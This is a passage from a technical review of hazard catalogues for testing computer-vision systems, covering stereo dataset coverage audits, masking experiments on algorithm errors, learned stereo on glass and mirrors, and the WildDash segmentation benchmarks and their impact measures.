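|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light sources | 19 | 12 | 2 | 5 |
| Medium | 10 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Object | 25 | 12 | 7 | 6 |
| Objects | 29 | 11 | 8 | 10 |
| Optomechanics | 25 | 9 | 2 | 14 |
| Electronics | 9 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Total | 117 | 47 | 21 | 49 |

The gaps are concentrated in the camera. The datasets cover nearly two thirds of the hazards from light sources but only about a quarter of those from the lens and the electronics together. A plausible reason is that people who build datasets use good cameras, calibrate them carefully and throw away faulty recordings. Such data can test an algorithm on difficult scenes, but they do little to test it on the dirt, misalignment and ageing that affect the camera on a working vehicle. The checklist has no entries for the "algorithm" location, presumably because a test image cannot show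 the assumptions built into the software.

Of the 47 entries, 26 occur in only one of the five families, and none occurs in all five. Combining datasets helps a lot, since the five together cover about three times as many hazards as the best one alone. Adding more images of the same kind seems to help much less. Middlebury has about 60 images with ground truth and yielded 14 hazards, while HCI and Sintel have more than 1,000 each and yielded 16. Part of the reason may be that a person can study 60 images far more closely than 1,000. Even so, the pattern supports the team's advice to make new datasets more difficult and more varied, but not necessarily larger.

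The disputed images deserve more attention than they get in the paper. The supplement lists 65 disputed images and 76 accepted ones, so the team rejected nearly half the candidates. If it had accepted every candidate, coverage would have been 58% instead of 40%.

Only 12 of the 65 disputed images come from the two computer-generated families, Freiburg and Sintel, while 30 come from HCI. One likely cause is that people have to measure the ground truth for real images. KITTI's makers used a laser scanner, and reflective, transparent and very dark surfaces disturb laser scanners too. Real images therefore tend to lack ground truth where the algorithm most needs checking. In the first audit, Zendel and colleagues had ground truth for 46% of KITTI's pixels overall but for only 37% of those inside the hazard areas.

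### The missing tests

Zendel and colleagues published a selection of 32 missing tests as a guide for people who build datasets. Half are border cases, which lie at the edge of the specification but should still give a meaningful output. The other half are negative test cases, which lie outside the specification, so the system should report that no valid output is possible. The table lists ten of the 32, slightly shortened.

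| HID | Missing test | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Several lamps stand at regular intervals along one epipolar line | Border |
| 259 | Half the scene is full of particles and the other half has none | Border |
| 310 | Two objects of different sizes look identical and lie on one epipolar line | Border |
| 926 | Both lenses are equally dirty, but in different places | Border |
| 245 | A cloud of pollen or small leaves obscures the whole scene | Negative |
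| 719 | The camera stands between two parallel mirrors | Negative |
| 790 | The left and right images are the same | Negative |
| 921 | A crack runs across the middle of the lens | Negative |
| 1094 | One of the two cameras is somewhat out of focus | Negative |
| 1261 | One camera delivers a negative image or swaps the colours | Negative |

A row of lamps (HID 12) can cause a large error. Suppose the cameras are half a metre apart, the focal length is 1,000 pixels, and the lamps are 50 metres away and 2 metres apart. Each lamp then has a disparity of 10 pixels, and neighbouring lamps are 40 pixels apart in the image. If the algorithm matches a lamp with its neighbour, it calculates a disparity of 50 pixels and places the lamp 10 metres from the car.

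Identical images (HID 790) cause the opposite error. Every disparity is zero, which corresponds to an infinite distance, so the road ahead appears empty whatever is on it. A wiring or software fault could cause this by delivering one camera's image twice. The test is easy to create by copying a file, so its absence from all five families is rather striking, though benchmark creators may not have considered it their job to test for broken equipment.

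The division into border and negative cases depends on the domain. An indoor system does not need to work in snow, so a snowstorm is a negative test for it. The team assumed a very demanding system that had to work indoors and on streets in bad weather. A manufacturer with a narrower specification would move some border cases into the negative group.

"Missing" is also a little too strong for two of the 32, because the analysts had a candidate image for each and rejected it. The supplement names these disputed images, one from HCI for HID 6 and one from Freiburg for HID 259.

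### What the percentage leaves out

One image is enough to cover an entry, whether the hazard in it is mild or severe. Light haze and dense fog both satisfy HID 183, although an algorithm may cope with haze and fail completely in fog. Zendel and colleagues acknowledge that one image per hazard is too little for statistics, and they recommend series of images in which a hazard gradually becomes stronger, to find the point at which the algorithm fails.

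Coverage also does not reflect how often a hazard occurs. A new image of two parallel mirrors raises the score by 1/117, or 0.85 percentage points, as does a new image taken with an unfocused camera, although a driver may never encounter the mirrors. An auditor could weight the entries by frequency or potential harm, but the catalogue contains neither, so the weights would have to come from accident records or a separate risk assessment.

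The audit misses almost all combinations of hazards, because its rules favour images that show one hazard alone. Such images make it easier to explain why an algorithm failed. But a dataset with one image of rain, one of dusk and one of a dark coat would score fully on all three hazards, even if no image showed a dark coat in the rain at dusk.

The result also depends on the analysts' judgement. Precise descriptions and a second analyst reduce disagreement, but the published figures do not separate disagreements from other reasons for rejecting an image, so it is unknown how often two analysts would independently reach the same coverage figure. One good image proves that a dataset contains a hazard, but an apparent gap may only mean that both analysts overlooked an image that shows it.

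For these reasons, the list of gaps is more useful than the percentage. A test engineer can see from the list which images to obtain next, and can check each gap without trusting the overall score.

### Automatic detection of hazards

Large driving datasets contain far more images than any team can inspect by eye. One shortcut is to run several algorithms on the dataset and look only at the images on which they do worst. Zendel and colleagues mention this method but warn that it biases the search towards whatever the error measure penalizes. It would also miss hazards that the chosen algorithms handle well but others do not.

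Another approach is to train a network to recognise the hazards. Zendel and his co-authors did this for WildDash 2, a dataset of 5,032 road scenes published in 2022. People had already graded each image as "none", "low" or "high" for ten broad groups of hazards. For each group, the researchers took ResNet50, a standard image-recognition network already trained on other pictures, trained it further on 80% of the images, and tested it on the remaining 1,060 or so.

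Zendel gives each classifier's accuracy, which is the share of images it graded the same as the people did. He also gives the full counts of right and wrong answers needed to calculate the last two columns of the table. "Commonest grade" is the accuracy of a program that ignores the image and always gives the most frequent grade. "Affected images flagged" is the share of images with the hazard that the classifier graded "low" or "high".

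| Hazard group | Accuracy | Commonest grade | Affected images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 53% | 51% | 68% |
| Road covering | 80% | 74% | 64% |
| Lens distortion | 74% | 90% | 61% |
| Car's own bonnet in view | 93% | 62% | 93% |
| Occlusion | 57% | 44% | 87% |
| Overexposure | 91% | 85% | 68% |
| Particles (fog, rain, snow) | 80% | 93% | 86% |
| Windscreen dirt and reflections | 75% | 63% | 86% |
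| Underexposure | 78% | 86% | 96% |
| Unusual vehicles or clothing | 94% | 94% | 12% |

Accuracy is a poor guide to how useful these classifiers are. The classifier for unusual vehicles and clothing has the highest accuracy, but it missed 56 of the 64 images it should have flagged. Its accuracy is high because such images are rare, so "none" is nearly always right. The classifier for particles is less accurate than a program that always answers "none", yet it flagged 66 of the 77 affected images, along with 181 unaffected ones. An auditor looking for fog, rain or snow would have had to check 247 images instead of 1,061 and would have missed only 11.

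According to Zendel, the classifiers reduce the work of finding interesting images about tenfold for six of the ten groups, including occlusion, overexposure and underexposure. The counts for severe overexposure agree fairly well with that. The classifier graded 56 images "high", and 41 of them were severely overexposed. Finding 41 by chance would have meant looking through about 480 images, nearly nine times as many as the 56. But the classifier gave a lower grade to the other 49 of the 90 severely overexposed images.

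Those errors matter more when the auditor declares a gap than when the auditor covers an entry. Covering an entry takes only one good image, and a classifier that misses half of the good images will still find one quickly. But the auditor can't declare a gap without being confident that no good image exists, and a classifier that misses so many can't provide that confidence.

The groups are also much broader than the entries of a specialised checklist. The "overexposure" group covers both a brightly lit object (HID 125) and an open square with hardly any shadows (HID 655), so a person still has to match each flagged image to an entry. The researchers regard the classifiers as prototypes and consider 5,000 images too few for reliable hazard detection in arbitrary road footage. Ordinary footage would probably also produce a larger share of false alarms, because hazards are rarer in everyday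 driving than in the WildDash 2 images, which the team chose for their difficulty.

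## Whether catalogued hazards make algorithms fail

A list of hazards is useful for testing only if algorithms do worse where the hazards occur. Zendel and colleagues checked this in 2015 on the images from their first audit. They outlined the area each hazard affected, ran six stereo algorithms on the images, and compared the errors inside the outlines with those elsewhere.

### Six algorithms and four masks

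The experts drew 236 outlines in 98 image pairs, 62 of them from KITTI and the rest from the two Middlebury datasets. The researchers then calculated the error in four kinds of region, which they called masks:

- the shape, which is everything inside the outline
- the bounding box, a rectangle around the shape
- a random box, which has the same size but a random position in the same image
- the whole image, apart from a strip on the left that the second camera may not see

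The random boxes are the most important control. Each has the same size as the bounding box and comes from the same image, so only the position differs. This matters because errors vary more when averaged over a small patch than over an entire image, and images that contain a hazard might be harder everywhere.

The error is a share of the pixels that have ground truth:

error = pixels whose disparity is missing or wrong by 2 pixels or more ÷ pixels with ground truth

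Suppose a shape contains 1,000 pixels, of which 600 have ground truth. The algorithm gets 400 of these right, is off by at least 2 pixels on 150 and returns no value for 50. The error is (150 + 50) ÷ 600, or 33%. The researchers chose a coarse threshold because they wanted to know whether an algorithm found roughly the right match, not how precisely it measured the distance.

All six algorithms use hand-written rules rather than learned models. The table shows the error in the shapes divided by the error in the whole images, as given in the 2017 journal version that Zendel reprints. The last two columns contain z values from a significance test, with signs set so that a positive value means the shapes were harder.

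| Algorithm | Ratio, Middlebury 2006 | Ratio, Middlebury 2014 | Ratio, KITTI | z, shape against whole image | z, shape against bounding box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD block matching | 1.47 | 1.47 | 1.17 | 4.79 | 4.54 |
| Census block matching | 1.89 | 1.58 | 1.69 | 5.95 | 3.22 |
| Semi-global matching | 1.95 | 1.67 | 1.86 | 4.89 | 2.74 |
| Cost-volume filtering | 1.55 | 1.76 | 1.28 | 2.19 | 0.36 |
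| PatchMatch | 1.49 | 1.65 | 2.31 | 4.03 | 0.20 |
| SCAA | 1.15 | 1.97 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.58 |

The 18 ratios range from 1.07 to 2.31 with a median of about 1.6, so the error rate in the hazard areas was typically about 60% higher than in the images as a whole. The ratios don't show how large the errors were, since a rise from 2% to 4% gives the same ratio as a rise from 30% to 60%. Newer and more complex algorithms generally had lower errors and a smaller absolute gap between the hazard areas and the whole images.

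### The significance test

The 2015 paper had no significance test. For the journal version, the researchers used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether the differences between paired measurements lean to one side of zero. For each image pair, they subtracted the error under one mask from the error under another. They ranked these differences by size, ignoring the signs, then restored the signs and added up the ranks. If neither mask is harder, the positive and negative ranks roughly cancel. The sum is then divided by its standard deviation:

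z = sum of signed ranks ÷ √(N × (N + 1) × (2N + 1) ÷ 6)

N is the number of nonzero differences. If the masks are equally hard, z falls outside −1.96 to 1.96 only 5% of the time. Suppose the shape is harder in eight of ten image pairs, and the two exceptions have the smallest differences. The signed ranks sum to 52 − 3 = 49, the standard deviation is 19.6, and z is 2.5, which is significant. Because the test uses ranks, the result cannot depend on one image with an extremely large difference alone.

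Comparing whole images with shapes gave a z of 9.64 for all six algorithms together. That figure is inflated because the researchers pooled the algorithms' results on the same images as if they were independent, but a blank wall, for example, can make several algorithms fail for the same reason. The average z for a single algorithm is 3.8, and six independent results of that strength would combine to about 9.3, so most of the increase from 3.8 to 9.64 comes from counting each image six times.

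The individual results are a better guide, and they still support the main finding. Five of the six exceed the threshold of 1.96, and four exceed 2.64, a stricter threshold that accounts for running six tests.

The exception is SCAA, which combines matches from several image resolutions and had a z of only 0.87. Its error nearly doubled in the hazard areas of Middlebury 2014, the largest increase of the six algorithms, but hardly rose in those of KITTI. KITTI supplied almost two thirds of the image pairs, so it probably determined SCAA's overall result.

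The comparison of whole images with random boxes gave a pooled z of −1.10, and the researchers accepted the hypothesis that the two do not differ. A non-significant result cannot prove that, since the test may have been too weak to detect a modest difference. Their argument doesn't depend on it, though, because they also compared the bounding boxes around hazards directly with the random boxes. The hazard boxes were significantly harder for every algorithm except SCAA.

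### Missing outputs and missing ground truth

The first three algorithms in the table delete small isolated patches and matches in areas with too little texture. The other three smooth the result with a filter instead. The first three may therefore leave a hole on a blank wall. This is the right response to a negative test case, but the error measure counts every pixel of the hole as wrong.

This scoring rule may explain the last column of the table. Shapes were significantly harder than bounding boxes only for the three algorithms that delete uncertain matches. An outline around a blank wall contains almost only wall, while its bounding box may include textured surroundings where these algorithms do produce distances. Separate counts of missing and wrong distances would have been more useful for safety, because a vehicle can slow down for an area with no data but has no reason to slow down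 for a nearby obstacle that appears far away.

The missing ground truth that the audit found in KITTI also weakens the result. KITTI has ground truth for only 37% of the pixels in the shapes, so an algorithm with an error of 30% on the measured pixels could have an error from 11% to 74% over all of them. Pixels that the laser scanner can't measure are probably hard for stereo matching too, so the KITTI ratios are more likely to be too low than too high. The Middlebury datasets provide better evidence because they have ground truth for more than 90% of the pixels in the shapes.

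The experiment also does not show whether the catalogue itself made a difference. The people who drew the outlines were vision experts, and they might have picked the same blank walls and overexposed windows without a list. The researchers could have settled this by having a second group of experts draw outlines without the catalogue, but they did not. They also did not publish separate results for each hazard, so common problems such as overexposure and missing texture could account for the whole effect. Hazards absent from all three datasets were not tested.

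### Difficult frames and small test sets

For the 2017 audit, Zendel and colleagues scored whole frames instead of outlined areas. The paper's abstract mentions nine algorithms, but the text names eight. Only one of the eight, MC-CNN, is learned. It uses a neural network to judge how well two image patches match. They used a version already trained on KITTI 2012, so its training data probably included some of the KITTI test images.

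Each frame went into one of five bins according to its share of wrong pixels, meaning those with a disparity error above 4 pixels. The easiest bin held frames with less than 5% wrong pixels, and the hardest held frames with at least 50%. In every dataset and for every algorithm, frames with a catalogued hazard were generally over-represented in the two hardest bins (at least 20% wrong pixels) and under-represented in the two easiest.

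This is weaker evidence than the masking experiment, partly because the audit's rules for choosing between images often favoured strong, large hazards and therefore difficult frames. A frame's score also does not show where the errors are. A hazard of the suggested minimum size covers 1/64 of the image, so even a complete failure there adds only 1.6 percentage points to the error. A frame with more than 20% wrong pixels must contain a much larger hazard or be difficult for other reasons too.

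The researchers then tested whether a few hazard frames could replace a full dataset. From Sintel's 1,064 frames, they took the 13 with annotated hazards and plotted each algorithm's average error over them. They did the same with 13 random frames and with the 13 easiest. The hazard frames distinguished the algorithms about as well as the random frames did, and the researchers concluded that challenging cases are "a representative subset of the entire dataset".

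That conclusion goes too far, because frames chosen for their difficulty cannot represent the typical error of a dataset. They might still rank the algorithms in the same order, but the paper gives no rank correlation and no count of algorithms that changed places. The results seem to justify the more modest claim that 13 hazard frames can reveal differences between algorithms and, unlike random frames, suggest why an algorithm failed.

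### Learned stereo on glass and mirrors

Learned networks have since become the standard approach to stereo vision, so results for hand-written algorithms may no longer apply. Glass and mirrors are a good test of this because some newer benchmarks score them separately. *NTIRE 2025 Challenge on HR Depth from Images* (Zama Ramirez, Tosi and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on Booster, a dataset of 12-megapixel images with many transparent and reflective objects. On the competition's web page, *NTIRE 2025* (CVLab Unibo), the organisers write that deep learning has definitely not solved depth estimation.

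The table shows the percentage of pixels with a disparity error above 2 pixels for the four competing teams and for CREStereo, an existing network used as the baseline.

| Entry | Glass and mirrors | Other surfaces | All pixels | Glass and mirrors ÷ all pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRC-B | 42.5 | 22.5 | 25.5 | 1.7 |
| Robot01-vRobotit | 45.2 | 28.8 | 30.0 | 1.5 |
| NJUST-KMG | 50.3 | 18.8 | 22.6 | 2.2 |
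| weouibaguette | 52.3 | 13.6 | 19.3 | 2.7 |
| CREStereo | 59.6 | Unclear | 35.8 | 1.7 |

The published figure of 8.3% for CREStereo's errors above 2 pixels on other surfaces must be a misprint. The same results give 13.9% for errors above 4 pixels, and the 2-pixel figure should include all of those. The organisers' remark that the baseline did best on other surfaces therefore seems to be mistaken.

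The ratios in the last column are close to those from the masking experiment, although the threshold is much stricter for such large images. A Booster image is more than three times as wide as a KITTI image, so an error of 8 pixels in Booster is comparable to an error of about 2 pixels in KITTI. At a threshold of 8 pixels, the four teams' error rates on glass and mirrors were only 14% to 24%, but these were 2.6 to 4.4 times their rates over all pixels. The datasets differ too much for an exact comparison with 2015, but learned stereo clearly has not removed this hazard.

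Booster also avoids one weakness of the masking experiment, because its masks are based on each surface's material rather than on where an expert expected an algorithm to fail.

The competition is also evidence that hazard cases should not replace a full dataset. The team weouibaguette had the lowest error of the four over all pixels but the highest on glass and mirrors. Five of the six pairs of teams change order between the two rankings. Four teams are a small sample, but an engineer who chose a network by its overall score would have picked the worst of the four for a building with many glass doors.

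In a second track, networks estimated depth from a single image. The best entry placed 88% of the pixels on glass and mirrors within about 5% of the true depth, compared with 82% on other surfaces. The next two entries also did better on glass and mirrors. One likely reason is that these networks do not match points between two views, so reflections that shift between views cannot cause matching errors. However, the organisers rescaled each result to fit the ground truth before scoring it, and they still saw failures on mirrors and water. The effect of a catalogued hazard depends partly on the algorithm, so test results from one kind of depth network may not apply to another.

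Whether a hazard makes an algorithm fail also depends on what counts as the right answer. Zama Ramirez and colleagues concede that a network has not necessarily failed if it gives the distance to the objects behind a window. But a robot that has to pick up a drinking glass needs the distance to the glass.

Researchers continued to report such failures in 2026. *Lite Any Stereo V2* (2026) says that the best existing methods can still fail in conditions such as strong reflections, transparent surfaces and severe changes in lighting. *PromptStereo* (2026) reports that FoundationStereo, a large network trained on 32 data-centre graphics processors, still performs poorly on reflective and transparent surfaces. *FAST* (2026) shows FoundationStereo and another leading network, S2M2, assigning the disparity of the background to parts of a transparent object. *PromptStereo* and *FAST* both show better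 results for their own methods. Such examples show that the failures exist, but not how common they are, because researchers tend to select images that favour their own work.

Scores for an entire class of surfaces are more informative. The KITTI 2012 benchmark has separate scores for reflective regions, and the network in *STEREOFLOW* (2026) ranks first on several of those scores.

Reflections can even help in narrow cases. *Disparity Estimation of Planar Reflective Surfaces Using Specular Reflections* (2026) presents a method that uses the reflection of a single light source to estimate the disparity of a flat, shiny surface. On synthetic objects without texture, it beat three pretrained networks inside the reflective areas.

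A fix for one hazard can also make another problem worse. The method in *Left-Right-Consistent Iterative Stereo Matching via Cross-Injection* (2026) makes the disparity estimates for the left and right images agree. In selected examples, it improved FoundationStereo's results on transparent and reflective surfaces, under lens flare and in areas without texture. But it lost some detail in background shrubs and occasionally worsened the existing smearing of street lamps against the sky. Engineers who fix a failure on one checklist entry should therefore repeat the tests for the others.

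## WildDash, a benchmark built from the catalogue

The two audits listed the hazards missing from existing datasets but did not supply images of them. In 2018, Zendel, Honauer and colleagues supplied such images in *WildDash*, a test dataset of road scenes for semantic segmentation that they built from the catalogue. They recorded which hazards each image contains, so anyone who tests a network can see which ones lower its score. WildDash extends the evidence to learned models, since the 2015 masking experiment covered only hand-written stereo algorithms.

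### From the catalogue to ten clusters

The team kept its task close to that of Cityscapes, a dataset of German and Swiss street scenes that was then the field's usual reference. The network receives a single colour image, taken facing forwards from roughly where a driver or front passenger would sit, and has 28 labels available. In a related task, instance segmentation, the network must also separate individual people and vehicles.

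The Cityscapes labels suit German streets, so the team extended the labelling rules to the rest of the world. An auto rickshaw, for example, counts as a motorcycle if it carries passengers and as a truck if it carries goods. The first edition applied its rules inconsistently. *Robust Semantic Segmentation with Ladder-DenseNet Models* (2018) reports confusion between the labels for cars and trucks, and for terrain and vegetation, and therefore scores networks on broader categories. The organisers released improved validation labels in September 2018, according to the WildDash changelog.

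The team then filtered and reworded the catalogue for this task, as in the 2017 stereo audit. The paper does not report how many entries remained or how many of them have an image in WildDash, so WildDash's own hazard coverage is unknown. This is odd given how carefully Zendel and his co-authors had measured the coverage of other datasets.

Ideally, a benchmark would score each hazard separately, but the team grouped the entries into ten risk clusters. They did so partly because real footage often contains too few examples of one hazard for a conclusive test, and also because the cause of an effect is often unclear from the image. Blur, for instance, can come from motion or an out-of-focus lens.

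| Cluster | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Blur | Motion blur, poor focus, compression artefacts |
| Coverage | Snow, leaves, unusual markings and other changes to the road's appearance |
| Distortion | Lens distortion, as from a wide-angle lens |
| Hood | The camera's own car is in view, usually its bonnet |
| Occlusion | Another object or the edge of the image hides part of an object |
| Overexposure | Areas that are too bright, glare, halos |
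| Particles | Mist, fog, rain or snow in the air |
| Underexposure | Areas that are too dark, twilight, night |
| Variations | Unusual examples of a class, such as a strange vehicle |
| Windscreen | Smudges, raindrops, wipers, reflections of the car's interior |

The clusters group hazards by their visible effect rather than by their source, as the catalogue does. The catalogue places low sun under the light source and a badly chosen exposure time under the electronics, but both fall into the "overexposure" cluster. An engineer can tell from a poor score there that the network fails on overexposed images, but not whether a sunshade or better exposure control would help. Some entries also have no obvious cluster. The catalogue has a parameter for objects that mirror one another, but a pedestrian reflected in a shop window fits none of the ten clusters well.

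### Dashcam frames and severity grades

The images come from YouTube dashcam videos whose makers had released them under an open licence or agreed individually to their use. The team looked for forward-facing videos that showed at least one hazard and included some frames before and after it. It picked about 1,800 frames from these and graded each one "none", "low" or "high" for each of the ten clusters. It also noted the setting and the shape of the road. The final selection mixes hazards, countries, seasons and types of road.

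Dashcam footage probably helps fill the largest gap identified in the 2017 audit, hazards that arise in the camera, because drivers film with cheap lenses through dirty windscreens.

A hazard counts as "high" if it clearly affects large parts of the image or changes how people or vehicles look. Any lesser effect counts as "low". Unlike the size limit in the stereo audit, this rule accounts for glare that covers only a distant pedestrian. But the grades are one team's judgement, and the paper does not report how often two people gave the same grade.

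The first edition has 70 public test images with ground truth and 141 hidden ones. The organisers withhold the ground truth for the hidden images so that nobody can tune a network to it. All of these images are positive tests, meaning scenes that the network should be able to handle. The hidden set also contains 15 negative test cases.

### Scoring the negative tests

Five of the negative images are altered street scenes: one is upside down, one is black and white, one has inverted colours, one has swapped colour channels, and one is cut up and rearranged. Another five show little or no scene, such as a close-up of a white wall, a black image with an error message, and noise from a bad transmission. The last five show real scenes that are unrelated to driving or only resemble it: clouds, an anthill, an indoor group photo, an aquarium and a toy road. Inverted and swapped colours were among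 the tests missing from the stereo datasets, so WildDash filled that gap, at least for segmentation.

Zendel and colleagues describe a paradox in scoring such images. By definition the network should fail, so "invalid" is the correct answer and every other answer is wrong. Yet an upside-down street still contains a road and cars, and it makes little sense to penalise a network that finds them. The benchmark therefore accepts either the label "void", which means invalid, or the label that a person would give the pixel. If a network labels half the pixels of the upside-down street correctly, marks 30% as void and gets the other 20% wrong, the benchmark counts 80% of the pixels as correct.

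A network that answered "void" everywhere would score perfectly on the negative tests but be useless on the road. The organisers discourage this by counting "void" as an error wherever an ordinary image has a real label. They also consider it cheating to process negative images differently, unless the software recognises them from their content alone. According to the WildDash FAQ, negative images make up 18.6% of the hidden set in the current edition and have the same weight in the overall score, called the meta average.

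For networks that have no void label, the organisers suggest a "quick /dirty hack" of marking a pixel as void whenever the network's confidence falls below a threshold. Ordinary images have a weight of 0.814 and negative images 0.186, so one point on the ordinary images counts as much as about 4.4 points on the negative ones. A threshold that lowers the score on ordinary images by two points must therefore raise the score on negative images by about nine to keep the overall score from falling. The 2018 baseline network was noticeably less confident on altered and out-of-scope images, so a threshold would tend to mark more of their pixels as void.

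Training a network to detect outliers can work better than applying a threshold. *Simultaneous Semantic Segmentation and Outlier Detection in Presence of Domain Shift* (2019) describes two networks trained to detect foreign content using street scenes with unrelated pictures pasted into them. They clearly beat all earlier entries on the negative images and also had the highest scores on the ordinary ones, so flagging foreign content did little to reduce their performance on ordinary scenes.

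The rule still has a drawback for safety. On a very dark ordinary image, a network that marks a doubtful region as void gets the same penalty as one that confidently labels a pedestrian as road. The stereo experiment had the same problem with holes in the depth map.

### Three baseline networks

Zendel and colleagues trained the same type of network three times: once on Cityscapes, once on a similar number of images from Mapillary Vistas (a larger, worldwide collection of street photographs), and once on all the public images in Mapillary Vistas, about six times as many. The table gives the mIoU on each test set in per cent.

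| Training images | Cityscapes | Mapillary Vistas | WildDash, hidden | WildDash, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 63.8 | 30.3 | 15.4 | 7.2 |
| Mapillary Vistas, part | 44.8 | 50.2 | 27.4 | 12.9 |
| Mapillary Vistas, all | 46.3 | 52.3 | 29.8 | 27.4 |

Variety mattered more than quantity for the ordinary WildDash images. Switching the training data from Cityscapes to an equally large part of Mapillary Vistas added 12 points, but using six times as many Mapillary images added only 2.4 more. The extra data more than doubled the score on the negative images, but there were only 15 of these, so a few could account for much of the gain. The network trained on all of Mapillary relied partly on position, and it confused road and sky at the top of the upside-down street image.

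### The impact measure

To measure the effect of one hazard, the team splits the images by severity grade and calculates the mIoU for each group:

impact = 1 − min(low, high) ÷ max(none, low)

Suppose a network has an mIoU of 0.60 on images without the hazard, 0.50 on mildly affected images and 0.30 on severely affected ones. The lower of the two scores on affected images is 0.30, and the higher of the scores on unaffected and mildly affected images is 0.60. The impact is therefore 1 − 0.30 ÷ 0.60 = 0.5, which means the hazard halves the score.

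The conference paper and its reprint in Zendel's thesis print the formula with "none" and "high" swapped. In the example, that version would give 1 − 0.50 ÷ 0.50 = 0, meaning that the hazard did no harm. The formula on the WildDash leaderboard has the two terms in the correct places, though it shows losses as negative numbers. The impacts published in 2018 also fit the corrected version.

The "low" group appears twice because the team regards mild cases as borderline. As a result, the impact can't be negative, because the smaller of "low" and "high" can never exceed "low", and the larger of "none" and "low" can never be less than it. The impact is zero only if the scores rise, or stay level, from "none" to "low" to "high". If a hazard had no effect and all six orders of the three scores were equally likely, five of them would still give an impact above zero, so a small impact is very weak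 evidence that the hazard has an effect.

The results for the network trained on all of Mapillary show the problem. The last column, calculated from the published scores, compares severely affected images with unaffected ones.

| Cluster | None | Low | High | Impact | High compared with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposure | 32.2 | 23.5 | 17.0 | 0.47 | −47% |
| Underexposure | 31.5 | 31.0 | 20.8 | 0.34 | −34% |
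| Hood | 32.9 | 27.8 | 22.4 | 0.32 | −32% |
| Blur | 29.0 | 32.2 | 26.6 | 0.17 | −8% |
| Distortion | 31.4 | 28.2 | 26.8 | 0.15 | −15% |
| Windscreen | 31.8 | 28.5 | 27.8 | 0.12 | −13% |
| Variations | 29.0 | 30.7 | 27.9 | 0.09 | −4% |
| Coverage | 31.0 | 28.6 | 32.8 | 0.08 | +6% |
| Occlusion | 26.4 | 32.1 | 30.4 | 0.05 | +15% |
| Particles | 30.2 | 29.3 | 29.3 | 0.03 | −3% |

The network did better on heavily covered roads than on clear ones, yet coverage has an impact of 0.08. In a test set of 141 images, only the top three clusters show a clear effect. The bonnet is surprisingly among them, possibly because the task had no label for the camera's own car and the team trained the network only on labels that count in the benchmark, so it had never learned to recognise one.

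The team attributed the low impact of particles to a cluster that mixed fog and heavy rain with light snowfall, so the result does not mean that fog is harmless. They planned to split the cluster, but the second edition kept it whole.

Because the hazards occur together, the measure also can't isolate one of them. A frame of a wet road at night may count under particles, windscreen, coverage and underexposure at once, and whichever of these causes the errors raises the measured impact of all four. The setting also affects the score. The same network scored 19.6 in tunnels and 36.6 at roundabouts, a difference as large as that between the best and worst exposure. Tunnels are dark and were rare in the training images, so some of the apparent effect of underexposure may come from unfamiliar surroundings. Computed corruptions avoid this problem because the tester adds one distortion to an otherwise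 unchanged image.

### WildDash 2

Zendel and four co-authors presented a much larger edition, WildDash 2, in *Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2022). It has 5,032 images, 4,256 public and 776 hidden. The hidden set contains 632 ordinary images, more than four times as many as before, and 144 negative ones, including drone footage, paintings of driving scenes and an indoor volleyball match. The team searched dashcam videos from more than 150 countries and took over 2,000 frames from regions that earlier datasets had neglected, such as Africa, the Middle East and Oceania. The team graded the frames for the same ten hazards, and those grades were later used to train the hazard classifiers.

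Much of the work went into the labels, because those in existing road datasets conflict. The labelling rules of Cityscapes and Mapillary Vistas both class pickups as trucks, but when Zendel's team checked the vehicles in Mapillary Vistas by hand, it found 2,654 pickups labelled as cars and only 33 labelled as trucks. A network that learned to match those labels would break the written rule. The team merged the labels of Cityscapes, Mapillary Vistas and the Indian Driving Dataset, split those that conflicted and added "van" and "pickup", which gave 80 categories. The leaderboard scores only the 19 standard Cityscapes classes and six others, including the camera's own car.

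WildDash 2 also introduced panoptic segmentation, which combines the two older tasks. The network labels every pixel and also separates countable objects such as cars, while sky or road remains one region. The score is the panoptic quality (PQ). A predicted segment matches a real one of the same class if their IoU is above 0.5, which guarantees that no real segment has two matches. For each class:

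PQ = average IoU of the matches × matches ÷ (matches + ½ × false positives + ½ × misses)

Suppose a street contains ten cars. The network outlines nine, of which six match real cars with an average IoU of 0.8. That leaves three false positives and four misses, so PQ is 0.8 × 6 ÷ (6 + 1.5 + 2), or 0.51. If the network outlines a car perfectly but labels it "truck", the result counts as both a false positive and a miss. The team therefore also calculates PQ for broad groups such as "vehicle", arguing that the group often matters more in practice than the exact class.

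For negative images, the scoring program keeps every object in the network's output that matches a person's best attempt at labelling the scene. It replaces regions the network marked as invalid with the correct label, so the network can earn points for those regions as well as for the objects it recognises.

### Hazards in the second edition

Zendel's team trained one network on Mapillary Vistas until its score stopped improving, then trained a copy further on an equal mix of Mapillary and public WildDash 2 images. The extra training raised PQ on the hidden WildDash 2 images from 37.6% to 42.2% and on the negative images from 17.1% to 21.1%. On Mapillary's own test images, PQ fell from 35.1% to 34.1%. Some of the gain may come from exposure to dashcam footage in general, because the public and hidden images come from the same kind of source.

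The paper cites the first network's weaker performance on WildDash 2 as a sign of the dataset's difficulty, but its own figures show the network scoring higher on WildDash 2 (37.6%) than on Mapillary (35.1%). This is probably because WildDash 2 scores far fewer classes, so the two percentages are not comparable.

This time the team used the Mann–Whitney U test to check whether each hazard's effect was statistically significant. The test ranks the scores of all images from two groups together and checks whether one group tends to rank lower. Unlike the signed-rank test used in the stereo study, it does not require paired scores. The table gives each hazard's impact on PQ as a percentage loss, with an asterisk where the p-value is below 0.05.

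| Cluster | Share of images graded high | Impact, Mapillary only | Impact, with WildDash 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 10.6% | 46.6%* | 21.0%* |
| Particles | 1.9% | 30.0%* | 14.8% |
| Windscreen | 4.1% | 28.7%* | 26.3%* |
| Underexposure | 6.7% | 28.4%* | 11.0%* |
| Blur | 6.0% | 22.6%* | 15.5% |
| Overexposure | 8.2% | 15.7%* | 6.7% |
| Variations | 0.5% | 12.3% | 6.1% |
| Hood | 18.9% | 8.8% | 6.3%* |
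| Occlusion | 41.0% | 3.3%* | 2.6% |
| Distortion | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The WildDash results are the best evidence so far that catalogued hazards harm learned segmentation. Seven of the ten clusters had a significant effect on the network trained only on Mapillary. With ten tests, a stricter threshold of 0.005 is sensible, and five clusters still meet it: coverage, underexposure, particles, windscreen and blur.

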